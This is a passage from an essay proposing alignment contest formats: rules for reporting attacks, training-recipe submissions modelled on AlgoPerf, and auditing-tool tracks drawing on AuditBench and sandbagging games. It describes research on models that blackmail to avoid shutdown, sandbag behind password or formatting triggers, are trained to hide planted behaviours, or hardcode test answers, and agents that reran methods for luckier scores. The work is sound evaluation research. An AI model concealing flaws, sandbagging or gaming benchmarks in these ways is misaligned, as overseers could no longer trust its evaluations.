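- The part of the claim that the attack contradicts. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw broadly enough to include violations of implicit policies. That is sensible for public safety reports, but a contest should accept only violations of what the entrant wrote.
- The exact target, including the version of the weights, any surrounding software and all settings. Of the 12 reporting forms that Longpre and colleagues compared, most asked only for the model's name, although developers also need the version and how the reporter reached it. At DEF CON, the organizers had set OLMo's separate safety filter more permissively than the judges expected, and participants could not see this, so it was unclear what some reports had actually broken.
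- What the attacker knew, had access to and spent, to show that they belong to class A. This includes failed attempts and every seed tried.
- The complete inputs and outputs, with an account of how the attacker chose them. AI Village asked how participants had sampled their data, what they had done to it and how much they had. The DEF CON software also logged every prompt and reply, so nobody could get away with reporting only the failures.
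- A script that reruns the attack, with the number of repetitions and the observed failure rate. Without the rate, nobody can compare the result with e.
- Whether the attacker has already made the result public. Organizers need to know this to decide how urgently to act, yet only two of the 12 forms asked.

The report should be short enough that people will file it. Existing forms range from 7 fields to 53, and Longpre and colleagues settled on six required fields with up to 30 in total. A contest can ask for more than a public hotline because its attackers are competing for money and its software can fill in much of the form from logs.

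### What an entrant may change afterwards

After a break is confirmed, the entrant will usually want to fix the method, and the rules have to prevent a fix from erasing the result. Entrants can safely correct typos in the documentation at any time if the code behaves as before, but changing a setting is more serious. NIST reserved the right to choose different parameters after an attack, in consultation with the submitter and other cryptographers. The equivalent for a recipe might be more training steps or more data. The organizers should allow such changes only at fixed dates, rerun every earlier attack on the new version, and give attackers time to adapt.

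Narrowing a broken claim is the most tempting way to repair it because it takes no effort. The DEF CON judges narrowed a claim when they excluded legal advice, which improved the public model card by giving users a warning. In a contest, however, narrowing would let an entrant dodge every break by adding another exception. The original claim should stay on record as broken, with the narrower one listed beside it as a new claim that nobody has yet had a chance to attack.

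If the fix introduces a new mechanism, the entrant should have to submit a new package. Castryck and Decru considered repairs to SIKE, such as having a trusted party generate the starting curve, and warned that their technique might weaken even the repaired scheme. NIST said in its call that cryptographers tend to understand a scheme less well if its designers arrived at it by repeatedly patching broken ones. The organizers should be just as suspicious of a recipe with a special correction for each published attack, and should print its past breaks next to its current score.

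## Submitting a training recipe

A training recipe has to work without its inventor in the room. The organizers supply a base model b and a random seed s, start the entrant's program R, and get back a set of weights:

w = R(b, s)

An entrant in this track makes a claim about the training recipe R, including how it behaves on seeds and base models the entrant never tried, unlike someone who submits only the trained weights w.

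A recipe is much more specific than the idea behind it. Thousands of different programs could implement "Train the model to answer under pressure as it answers when asked plainly." *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), the study behind Anthropic's AI research agents, includes two proposals built on this idea, both meant to make a small model called Gemma-2-2B less deceptive. One, by a human researcher, suggests a learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) of about 10⁻⁴ and roughly 1,000 examples, and calls these starting values to tune. The other, by an AI agent, sets the learning rate at 5 × 10⁻⁵, the seed at 42 and the number of passes through the data at one, with the remaining constants in the submitted code. Only the agent's proposal is a recipe, because someone else had to fill the gaps in the human one before training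 could start.

### AlgoPerf

The best model for this track is AlgoPerf, a contest for algorithms that train neural networks quickly. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, publishes the contest's rules, code and baseline entries. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues explain why they designed it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023). Researchers had proposed well over a hundred training algorithms, and nobody could say which was best. The main evidence for a new algorithm usually came from its inventors, who also chose which algorithms to compare it with. Alignment methods have much the same problems today.

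An AlgoPerf entrant writes four functions, which update the network's weights, set up the algorithm's internal records, select the training examples for each step, and set how many examples a step uses. The organizers fix the network, the data, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and the hardware, a machine with eight V100 graphics processors. The eight tasks include translation, speech recognition and MRI reconstruction. Each run is timed until the network reaches a set target on validation data, which the algorithm does not train on. A run that misses the target within its time budget is treated as taking infinite time.

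Most training algorithms have settings, called hyperparameters, that someone must choose, and a poor choice can make a good algorithm perform badly. AlgoPerf has two rulesets for choosing them. Under external tuning, the entrant supplies a range of settings that is the same for every task, or a list of five combinations. The organizers try five combinations and score the fastest. Under self-tuning, the entrant leaves no settings for the organizers to choose, and any searching the algorithm does counts as training time, though the time budget is three times as long.

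Under both rulesets, the organizers repeat the whole exercise five times with different seeds and take the median time. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that on one image task, the baseline and two entries reached the target in at least one of the five repetitions and narrowly missed it in others. If each had been run only once, whether it passed would have depended on luck.

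The organizers also altered the tasks, for example by changing how the network's units respond to their inputs. They drew these held-out variants only after entrants could no longer change their code. An entry that failed on a variant also lost its score on the original task, so tuning an algorithm narrowly to the eight public tasks was risky.

### What the first round showed

Ten teams sent in 18 submissions. The winner under external tuning, a version of the Distributed Shampoo algorithm, trained networks about 28% faster than the baseline on average. The self-tuning winner, Schedule Free AdamW, was about 8% faster than its own baseline, and no other self-tuning entry beat that baseline.

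Distributed Shampoo won AlgoPerf by doing reasonably well on nearly all of the eight tasks, though it was the fastest entry on only two. CASPR Adaptive got a valid time on only half the tasks and still came third in average speed-up. To avoid rewarding such uneven results, AlgoPerf scores how often an entry comes close to the fastest time, so failing any task lowers its score a lot. An alignment contest needs a similar rule, because a recipe that makes a model much more honest but slightly more willing to help with weapons could have an excellent average score.

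Scoring took more than 4,000 training runs and about 49,240 hours on the eight-processor machines, or close to 394,000 processor-hours. To save money, Kasimbeg and colleagues propose cutting the repetitions from five to three and dropping the held-out variants, since ignoring the variants only swapped two entries in the external-tuning ranking. They acknowledge that the variants may have discouraged entrants from overfitting, which cannot be determined by reanalyzing the scores.

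The organizers drew two conclusions that apply directly to alignment. One is that a training method must be fully specified, with no settings left for the user to choose. A contest can't compare a family of update rules if readers have to find the right settings themselves.

A contest can measure only implementations, not the ideas they express. AlgoPerf's engineers had trouble making two versions of the same network match. The software frameworks JAX and PyTorch start a network from different random weights by default and compute one common function differently, and the gap in speed could reach 60% before the engineers closed it. A cryptographic attack often defeats the mathematical design, whatever code implements it, but a bad score for a training recipe shows only that this program failed. Another team may enter a better program based on the same idea next year.

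### What an alignment recipe must contain

AlgoPerf entries can be small because the benchmark fixes the data and the loss function. In alignment, these are most of the method, so an entry has to include them and will be larger.

**Data, or the program that generates it.** Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) show in *Teaching Claude Why* how much can depend on one step in making the data. They trained Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. A model drafted each conversation, then rewrote the answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The trained model misbehaved in about 1% of tests with the full procedure and in 19% without the rewrite. Describing the data only as "conversations containing ethical advice" would have left out the rewrite.

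Entrants should submit the generating program, every prompt in it and the exact version of any model it calls, along with a sample of the output. A finished data file is enough only if the recipe uses the same data for every base model. Many recipes instead use text from the model being trained, as did 74% of the methods that Chen and colleagues' agents proposed. The data for these recipes cannot be generated until the organizers have chosen a base model.

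**Loss functions and the order of stages.** Chen and colleagues restricted the methods their agents could use to reduce sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Agents that could only train the model to imitate example answers closed at most 4.5% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, although they could build almost any data they liked. Adding a second loss term, which keeps the model close to a chosen set of output probabilities, raised that to 18.7%. Agents with no restrictions closed 26.4%. Each condition was a single run on one small model, but the differences are large enough that "we fine-tuned on honest answers" clearly doesn't describe a recipe adequately.

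The order of training stages can also matter. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes a method from Chloe Li and colleagues that trains a model on documents explaining its intended values before showing it examples of good behaviour. The package has to specify where each stage starts and stops, and which weights pass to the next one.

**Default settings.** AlgoPerf's self-tuning rule is the better one to copy. If a setting should depend on the size of the base model, the program can calculate it. If the recipe trains several versions and keeps the best, the program must choose among them, and the time spent on all of them must count. The organizers should also pick the seeds. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of these the agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

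The format needs to specify a **compute cap**. Chen and colleagues set a half-hour limit, which allows hundreds of attempts but rules out long reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own outputs. A contest could offer a small and a large compute budget. The cap should include the compute used to generate data. Otherwise, a well-funded entrant could spend heavily on model calls beforehand and submit a final step that fits under the cap.

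The organizers need to set a minimum standard for ordinary ability, because a model that refuses everything is safe but useless. Chen and colleagues tested general knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following with 200 to 300 questions each. They rejected a method if its 95% confidence interval on any test fell entirely below the untrained model's. With so few questions, a method could lose up to about 11 to 13 percentage points and still pass. For each of the ten failures they studied, the reported method made instruction-following worse, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and all of these methods passed.

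A stricter gate is practical. For a model that gets 70% of questions right, the same rule would need about 3,600 questions to detect a three-point loss, and fewer if the organizers compared the two models question by question. The organizers also need to test harmless requests, because otherwise the contest would reward the models that refuse the most. When Chen and colleagues' agents worked to raise the score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the methods rejected for refusing too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap to a perfect score, while the accepted methods closed 28.6%.

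The format needs to specify **what information the recipe may not use**, including the test questions, close copies of them, and answers from a stronger model. In Chen and colleagues' set-up, an AI monitor checks the code for banned sources before training starts. Each agent must also write a final description of its method before seeing any results, and another monitor rejects the method if the code does something materially different. This fixed description is a good substitute for NIST's written specification, and it prevents entrants from inventing a rationale after they see their scores. Anthropic has released the whole system as open source, so organizers could build on it.

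The base model can also leak information if its initial training data included web text about a test. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this by using models whose initial training ended before the company published the test.

### What a small contest would cost

Suppose ten teams each submit a recipe, and the organizers run every recipe on four base models with three seeds. They would train 10 × 4 × 3 = 120 models. A standard recipe for comparison adds 12, and the organizers must also test the four base models without any recipe applied. If they used AlgoPerf's external tuning rule, with five combinations of settings per run, the submissions would require 600 trained models instead of 120.

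The contest uses four base models because results on one can mislead. According to The Decoder, Li's method cut harmful behaviour from 54% to 7% on Qwen3-32B and from 68% to 5% on Qwen2.5-32B. A rival method, OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, reduced it to 14% on Qwen3-32B but only to 48% on Qwen2.5-32B. The two methods would have looked fairly close in a contest that used only Qwen3-32B.

The estimates below cover the 120 entrants' models. The half-hour training budget, the 100 audits and the hourly wage come from Chen and colleagues, and the other quantities are assumptions. In each automated audit, one AI model tries to draw out bad behaviour through conversation, and a judge model scores the result.

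| Work | Amount per model | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Training, small budget | Half an hour on one processor | 60 processor-hours |
| Training, large budget | 24 hours on eight processors | 23,040 processor-hours |
| Automated audits for one failure | 100 conversations | 12,000 conversations |
| Automated audits for ten failures | 1,000 conversations | 120,000 conversations |
| Examination by an expert | Eight hours at $150 an hour | $144,000 |

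At $4 per processor-hour, training would cost $240 with the small budget and about $92,000 with the large one. Training accounted for almost all the expense in AlgoPerf, because examining a result only required checking how long training took. In an alignment contest, examining the result could easily cost more than training. Attacks would add to the cost, because the organizers would have to rerun a promising attack on all 12 models from the same recipe.

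The obvious way to save money is to run the automated tests on every model and send only the models from the best three recipes to human experts. That leaves the experts 36 models and reduces their bill to $43,200. The first cut should be generous, though, because cheaper tests can change the ranking. Kasimbeg and colleagues found that the external-tuning winner would have come second if they had used a cheaper set of three tasks.

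A contest of this size can show that one recipe is much better than another, but not that any recipe is safe. Even if all 12 models from a recipe pass, the organizers can be 95% confident only that the recipe's failure rate is below about 22%, and only if they treat the four base models as interchangeable.

### Hitting the target without improving the model

The main objection to a recipe track is that an alignment contest, unlike AlgoPerf, would not measure what its organizers care about. AlgoPerf measures training speed directly, by how soon a network reaches an error target, whereas a model that scores better on an honesty test may only have learned how to behave on that test.

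Kutasov and colleagues ran into this problem while fixing a real fault. In fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three kinds of scenario, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then wrote thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted the temptation.

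| Training data | Size in tokens (word fragments) | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, with better reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about the same as with 85 million |

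A contest that scored only these scenarios would have rated the 85-million-token recipe and the advice recipe about equal. But training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, and the model trained on advice did better in those audits. Kutasov and colleagues call the test-like approach risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

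Chen and colleagues got a similar result when they let agents work on a single benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model is reading. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% and −11.9% on two others that the agents had not seen. The negative figure means that the model got worse. Lindsey (2026), writing from inside Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, also says that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Inspecting the data beforehand is not enough either, because Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

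These results are a strong argument against a contest with one public test, but they don't rule out a recipe track. Chen and colleagues had agents improve three to five benchmarks at once and scored each method by a geometric mean, so a method got zero if any benchmark didn't improve. Their top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The gains mostly held up in audits with newly invented scenarios and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Organizers of an alignment competition should keep the held-out tests that AlgoPerf's organizers want to drop. They should also publish the public and hidden scores side by side, because a wide gap is a reason to distrust the recipe.

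Small differences at the top of such a ranking probably mean little. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places on two of their leaderboards, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is safer. For deception, a method from the middle scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7, a difference well within the margin of error. A method from the bottom scored 8.1, worse than the untrained model's 7.5, even though it had improved on the public benchmarks. Organizers could therefore reasonably name a group of good recipes instead of a single winner.

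An audit is also no longer independent once people use it to guide training. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using audit scores to choose among more than 50 attempts. The best attempt scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. That is impressive for about 60 hours' work, but the score comes from the same kind of audit that guided the search. A contest with repeated rounds would need a fresh audit for the final round.

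A good initial score also doesn't guarantee that the improvement will last, because companies often train a model further after its safety training. Kutasov and colleagues found that gains from training on documents about Claude's constitution survived later reinforcement learning, but that reinforcement learning was also aimed at harmlessness. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. The organizers could give every model the same extra training on ordinary work, such as coding, and then test it again.

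### The unlearning contest

The NeurIPS 2023 machine unlearning contest had a target that was hard to measure, so it defined success as similarity to a reference model. Unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training data, for instance when someone asks a company to delete their photographs. The sure way to do this is to retrain from scratch without the data, but that takes a lot of compute. Contestants submitted code meant to get close to the same result much faster. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz et al., 2024) reports that 1,121 teams made 1,923 submissions.

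The organizers trained a model to guess people's ages from photographs, then named a group of people it had to forget. Each program received the trained model and had roughly 20% of the time that retraining would take. An ideal program would produce models that nobody could tell apart from retrained ones. Formally, for any set S of possible models,

Pr[retrained model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[unlearned model in S] + δ

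and the same must hold with the two models swapped. With δ fixed at a small value, a smaller ε means better forgetting.

Nobody can calculate ε directly for a large network, so the organizers estimated it by attack. They ran each program 512 times and compared the results with 512 retrained models. For every photograph to be forgotten, they recorded how confident each model was in the right answer, then tried many simple rules for guessing from that number which kind of model it came from. They kept the most successful rule. If it mistakes an unlearned model for a retrained one with frequency FPR, and makes the opposite mistake with frequency FNR, the estimate is

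ε = max{ log[(1 − δ − FPR)/FNR], log[(1 − δ − FNR)/FPR] }

When δ is negligible and both error rates are 50%, the rule is no better than guessing and ε is 0. When both are 25%, ε is log 3, or about 1.1. The organizers converted these values into points, averaged them over the photographs, and multiplied the result by two ratios that compare the model's accuracy with a retrained model's. In their later analysis, a program that removed 99% of the network's weights had the best forgetting score of the leading entries, but the accuracy ratios also reduced its score the most.

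Several leading entries beat the established methods, but Triantafillou and colleagues point out that the entrants had tuned their programs to this score. When they tried the programs on a set of handwritten characters with little or no retuning, only some still beat the established methods. The organizers had also saved money by starting all 512 runs of a program from one trained model, and a fuller analysis showed that this shortcut had led them to underrate one of the leading entries. They could not reproduce the fifth-place entry, even though it was submitted as code.

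Later researchers have taken up both the methods and the doubts. *Deep Unlearn* (2024), a benchmark of unlearning methods for image classifiers, cites accounts by six of the top seven teams. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) cites the contest alongside newer work on language models, including *Catastrophic failure of LLM unlearning via quantization* (2025). Companies routinely quantize models, storing their weights with fewer digits to save memory, and this can bring back knowledge that a model had apparently forgotten. Organizers of an alignment contest should therefore repeat at least some of their tests on quantized models.

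The organizers could also use a reference model if they plant a flaw in a base model themselves. The reference would be a twin that had the same training without the flaw. A recipe meant to remove the flaw should produce models that are hard to tell from the twin, both on the trigger and on ordinary requests. Flaws that arise by themselves, such as the blackmail that Kutasov and colleagues studied, have no clean twin, so the organizers have to rely on hidden tests and audits.

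## Submitting an auditing tool

Audits can miss things too. A contest can measure how often by running auditing tools on models whose flaws the organizers already know. Each entry needs a contract that settles what the tool receives, what it may spend and what it must return:

(p, L, E) = T(target model, extra material, budget)

The tool reports the probability that the target model has a hidden flaw, a list of suspected behaviours with the most likely first, and evidence that a person can check. It might also receive extra material, such as a sample of the target's training data or a clean model to compare it with. Teams of people have audited deliberately flawed models, and their success depended heavily on what they received.

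### What people found with different access

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how four teams investigated one of the company's models, which had a hidden aim of pleasing its grader. Each team first investigated freely. The organizers then told it about one of the model's 52 unusual behaviours, and the team had to explain the cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. The three teams that had a sample of the training data succeeded, and the one without it failed.

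The data included a small set of documents describing the grader's supposed errors, so a team that found them could learn the answer from them. The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that people can often label, and searched for features linked to "potentially concerning behaviors". Anthropic then found the documents just as easily by running an ordinary text search for the same phrase on the training data, so the team's success doesn't show that the autoencoder was better than text search. The autoencoder did do better from a harder starting point, when given only a recipe with unwanted chocolate in it. Text search returned more recipes, while the autoencoder showed features about grader errors.

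Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. The teams also differed in their access to the model itself, so the game cannot isolate the effect of the data. An ordinary model's flaws may not be traceable to a small set of documents.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a harder game, run mainly by the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to say which ones were sandbagging and on which tasks. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging. Cedar imitated a much weaker model on most tasks unless the input contained a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when the description of its software tools had the usual four-space indentation. Changing the indentation to two spaces restored its full ability.

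The other three were decoys. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was a weak model padded with layers that did nothing, so it looked bigger than it was. The blue team found Yew's mistakes suspicious because they expected more from a model of its apparent size.

In phase one, the blue team had the models' weights and 160 person-hours but could not fine-tune. They classified one of the five models correctly and recommended deploying only Cedar. In phase two, they had 80 more hours and could fine-tune on up to 16 worked examples per test. Training Cedar on a single correct answer raised its scores so much that the team became 96% confident it was sandbagging, up from 25%.

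The extra access also led the team to change a right answer to a wrong one. They trained Oak on other tasks, saw no improvement in its hacking, and cut their confidence that it was sandbagging from 93% to 49%. They ran out of time to train it on a hacking example. Taylor and colleagues later found that doing so would have raised its score by about 35 percentage points. In the end, the team got two of five answers right.

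*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit at Anthropic in which people did much better. Three of the five models audited had learned to sabotage the company's work, but not to hide it. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations, and one experienced researcher then had two hours to study the results.

| Audit | What the auditors had | Result |
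|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective, three teams | The model and a sample of its training data | All three correct |
| Hidden objective, one team | The model, no training data | Failed |
| Sandbagging, phase one | Weights, 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 models correct |
| Sandbagging, phase two | Fine-tuning as well, 80 more hours | 2 of 5 models correct |
| Overt sabotage | An automated agent's conversations, two hours | 5 of 5 models correct |

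The rows are not a fair ranking of access levels, because Taylor's red team was trying to fool the auditors and Treutlein's saboteurs were not. Even within the sandbagging game, phase two brought more time as well as more access. But the differences are big enough that a contest should never compare tools with different access in one ranking. Four levels would cover most methods:

- **Chat.** The tool can set the system prompt (standing instructions to the model), send messages and continue conversations.
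- **Full control of the text.** It can also write the start of the model's answer, have the model write the user's next message, or have it continue raw text outside any conversation.
- **Internals.** It can also read and alter weights and activations, but not train the model.
- **Training.** It can also fine-tune copies of the model.

People often call the first two levels "black-box", which hides a large difference, since ordinary chat products offer only the first.

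Training data and a clean comparison model should be separate options, because either could accompany any level. Taylor and colleagues gave the blue team a weak model they could trust but banned them from trying to work out which original models the targets came from. This ban suits an outside evaluator who has no earlier version of the model. A developer auditing its own model would have that version, which helps a lot because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that show up in a comparison. Taylor and colleagues relied on the blue team to follow the ban voluntarily, but a contest that runs entrants' code on its own machines can enforce it by withholding the original and cutting off network access.

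### Why human audits do not scale to a contest

Someone who has learned what was wrong with a model cannot audit it blind again, so each new trial needs new people or new models. Taylor and colleagues had one blue team, and they say they could not estimate how often its methods would succeed.

Using new people to test each tool is also expensive. The final sandbagging game took 240 blue-team hours for five models, or $36,000 at the $150 an hour assumed earlier for expert examination. Testing 20 tools that way would take 20 separate teams and $720,000, and one tool might do better than another only because it had a better team.

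An auditing tool can start each audit with no memory of earlier ones. Anthropic tested AI agents this way in 2025 on its hidden-objective model. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that another Anthropic agent, built to hold hundreds of probing conversations at once, uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. An agent may still know about a published set of targets, because its underlying model may have trained on web pages about them. Organizers therefore need new targets for each round, or an agent whose training ended before they published the old ones.

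### How AuditBench's targets were made

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public test of this kind. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model, each trained to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in nearly any conversation. Others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, a model may give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, or hide messages about AI welfare in text apparently meant for training other models.

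The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. For transcript distillation, they fine-tuned the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. For synthetic document fine-tuning, they used 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour, and the model learns to behave as the documents say it does.

Many of the resulting models would admit to the behaviour. When Sheshadri and colleagues ran tests designed to extract confessions, document-trained models confessed on about 51% of prompts and transcript-trained models on 9%. The researchers therefore added a second stage of training, in two versions. They collected conversations in which the model confessed and had another model rewrite its answers to remove the admission. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on the rewritten answers. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization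 (KTO) also uses the original confessions, as examples to avoid, and produces models that confess less. Both versions include conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, so that the model keeps it while learning to hide it. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession gives 56 models.

The first batch of KTO models had an unintended fault. They sometimes finished an answer and then wrote the user's reply to it, because on average 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message where the model's answer should have been. An automated scan found this in about a fifth of the audit transcripts, almost all from KTO models. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran every experiment. In the worst-affected model, the rate fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

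In a contest with prizes, an entrant could have used that fault to recognize KTO models without finding any planted behaviour. Organizers should scan their targets for accidental quirks before the contest opens and give each set of targets a version number, because scores on a faulty set do not apply to the corrected one.

### What the investigator agent found

To compare tools, Sheshadri and colleagues built an investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. The agent always has plain chat, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it has one additional tool. It works until it has written 25,000 tokens, then narrows its findings to at most ten predictions. A judge model decides whether any of them captures the planted behaviour. With 16 runs for each of the 56 targets in each configuration, the full comparison takes 11,648 audits.

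| What the agent had besides plain chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User messages with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Text completion has the target model continue raw text, such as the start of a memo. User-message sampling has it write what the user says, and prefilling forces its answer to begin with chosen words. All three move the target away from its usual role as an assistant, in which it has learned to keep its secret. In the top three rows, another model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returns all the results. Petri is Anthropic's open-source auditing agent. The investigator could read the 50 most suspicious conversations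 from an earlier Petri run. Honesty steering is meant to make the target more honest by adding a fixed pattern to its activations.

These averages cover targets of very different difficulty. Across all configurations, success averaged 51.3% on document-trained models with SFT and 22.2% on transcript-trained models with KTO, the hardest group. On that group, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

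A tool's score can depend heavily on the choice of target models. The winning tool, text completion with generated prompts, succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO. Since the four groups of models are the same size, its overall rate of 58.0% implies only about 31% on transcript-trained models. It probably does better on document-trained models because continuing raw text resembles the way they learned their behaviour. Organizers could therefore make the same tool look excellent or mediocre by choosing different targets. They should include several types of target and publish results for each, because nobody knows which type a naturally flawed model would resemble.

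Tools that read or alter the model's internals were disappointing. On document-trained models with SFT, these five tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for plain chat. On KTO models, they scored 3.5 to 3.8 points below plain chat. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also reports no clear gains for agents from current tools such as activation oracles, which describe a model's activations in words.

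The researchers adjusted their tools on 12 of the 56 targets, covering six behaviours. Their main example of a sparse autoencoder helping comes from one of those 12, where it raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8. Reporting results on development targets is normal in research, but a contest should keep those targets out of the final score. It should also run each tool four times on each of four times as many targets, with new behaviours, rather than 16 times on each target. The total number of runs would be the same, but the results would better predict how a tool will do on the next flaw, because 16 runs on one target mostly measure how lucky the agent was.

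### Good evidence that does not help

Running the whole agent for every design decision would have been too slow, so Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool's output by itself. In one test, a model reads all of the output in a single prompt and makes ten predictions. In another, a judge that knows the planted behaviour decides whether each piece of output would help an auditor find it. Some tools that did well in these tests helped the agent little or not at all, a difference the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap and attribute to three causes.

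Agents often ignored a useful tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered basic text completion, the agent never called it. Agents with prefilling often forced the target to begin its response with words it would probably have used anyway. Generating the prompts automatically helps because the agent no longer has to think of good ones or keep calling the tool.

Other tools misled agents. Models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they did not have, and agents spent their time investigating these false confessions. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with plain chat, and about half of them used their questions to test Petri's ideas, such as self-preservation. They found deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for plain chat, but found a concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Petri helped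 agents find some flaws, but it also displaced direct questioning that was already working.

Agents also failed to draw the right conclusion from what they saw. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong hint, but the agents asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. In another case, the Petri summaries described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agents mistakenly reported sycophancy.

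The judge in the second test has an unfair advantage because they already know about the cheating and will see at once that programming formats are relevant. An auditor without that knowledge has to pick the clue out of a long list of features, most of which mean nothing.

### Tool, agent, or tool with a fixed agent

The format has to say which of three things an entrant is submitting, since each would produce a different winner.

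A contest could accept a tool alone and score its output. This takes few resources and gives interpretability researchers a fair chance to show that their method extracts real information. But because of the tool-to-agent gap, the prize could go to a tool whose output no auditor can use. Such tests are best left to entrants as a quick check during development, which is how Sheshadri and colleagues used them.

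A developer wants something that finds the flaw, and whole agents come closest to that, so the competition could accept them. Entrants could combine tools, and nobody would have to guess how a tool should present its results. But an entry built on the strongest available language model might win using only plain chat, and organizers would then learn little about auditing methods. They can limit this by publishing a list of permitted models and running each one with plain chat as a baseline.

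The remaining option is AuditBench's. Entrants submit a tool, the organizers' agent uses it, and the score is the improvement over the same agent without it:

uplift(T) = success rate with T − success rate without T

The best tool in AuditBench has an uplift of 22.5 points, while honesty steering has an uplift of −13.2. Other researchers have begun to evaluate tools this way. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) measures interpretability tools by the uplift they give to an agent that predicts a model's behaviour. *Distill to Detect* (2026) reuses AuditBench's public investigator, with 30 sessions per model, to check whether a new method makes hidden preferences easier to find.

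The objection to using a fixed agent is that its weaknesses count against the tool. Haiku 4.5 is weak by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger agent might have understood the clue about programming formats. Entrants would also design for this agent's habits, so a tool could win and then be useless to people or to next year's models. To help with this, the organizers could run every tool with two agents, one small and one much stronger, and publish both uplifts. They could also let entrants write the tool's instructions, up to a set length, since an agent that ignores a tool may not have understood what it was for.

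Everything else the agent reads has to stay the same for all entrants. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave Petri's auditor extra material and measured how much reward hacking (cheating on impossible coding tasks) it elicited from the target, on a scale from 1 to 10. In one pairing of auditor and target, access to a real codebase cut the score from 4.8 to 1.3. In another, transcripts of the target taking a related benchmark raised it from 1.7 to 6.1, and the benchmark's abstract alone produced most of that effect. Neither resource had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours the researchers tested. An entrant could therefore gain more by adding a well-chosen paragraph to a tool's instructions than by building a better tool, so the organizers should publish the instructions of every winning entry.

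AuditBench's best tools contain a language model of their own, so a submitted "tool" could also run a complete audit internally and return the answer for the fixed agent to copy. AuditBench's limit of 25,000 tokens does not count tool output. One large call to a prompt-generating tool can return 100 responses of up to 128 tokens each, or 12,800 tokens in total, and the Petri tool drew on about 318 conversations per target from before the audit. Some of the measured uplift may therefore come from extra compute. A contest should count every model call, including calls to the target, against a budget and restrict which models a tool may use internally.

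Under those rules, the best main competition is one in which fixed agents run the submitted tools, because the results show which method helped. Whole agents deserve a separate ranking, which would matter more to a developer choosing an auditor today.

### What the tool must return

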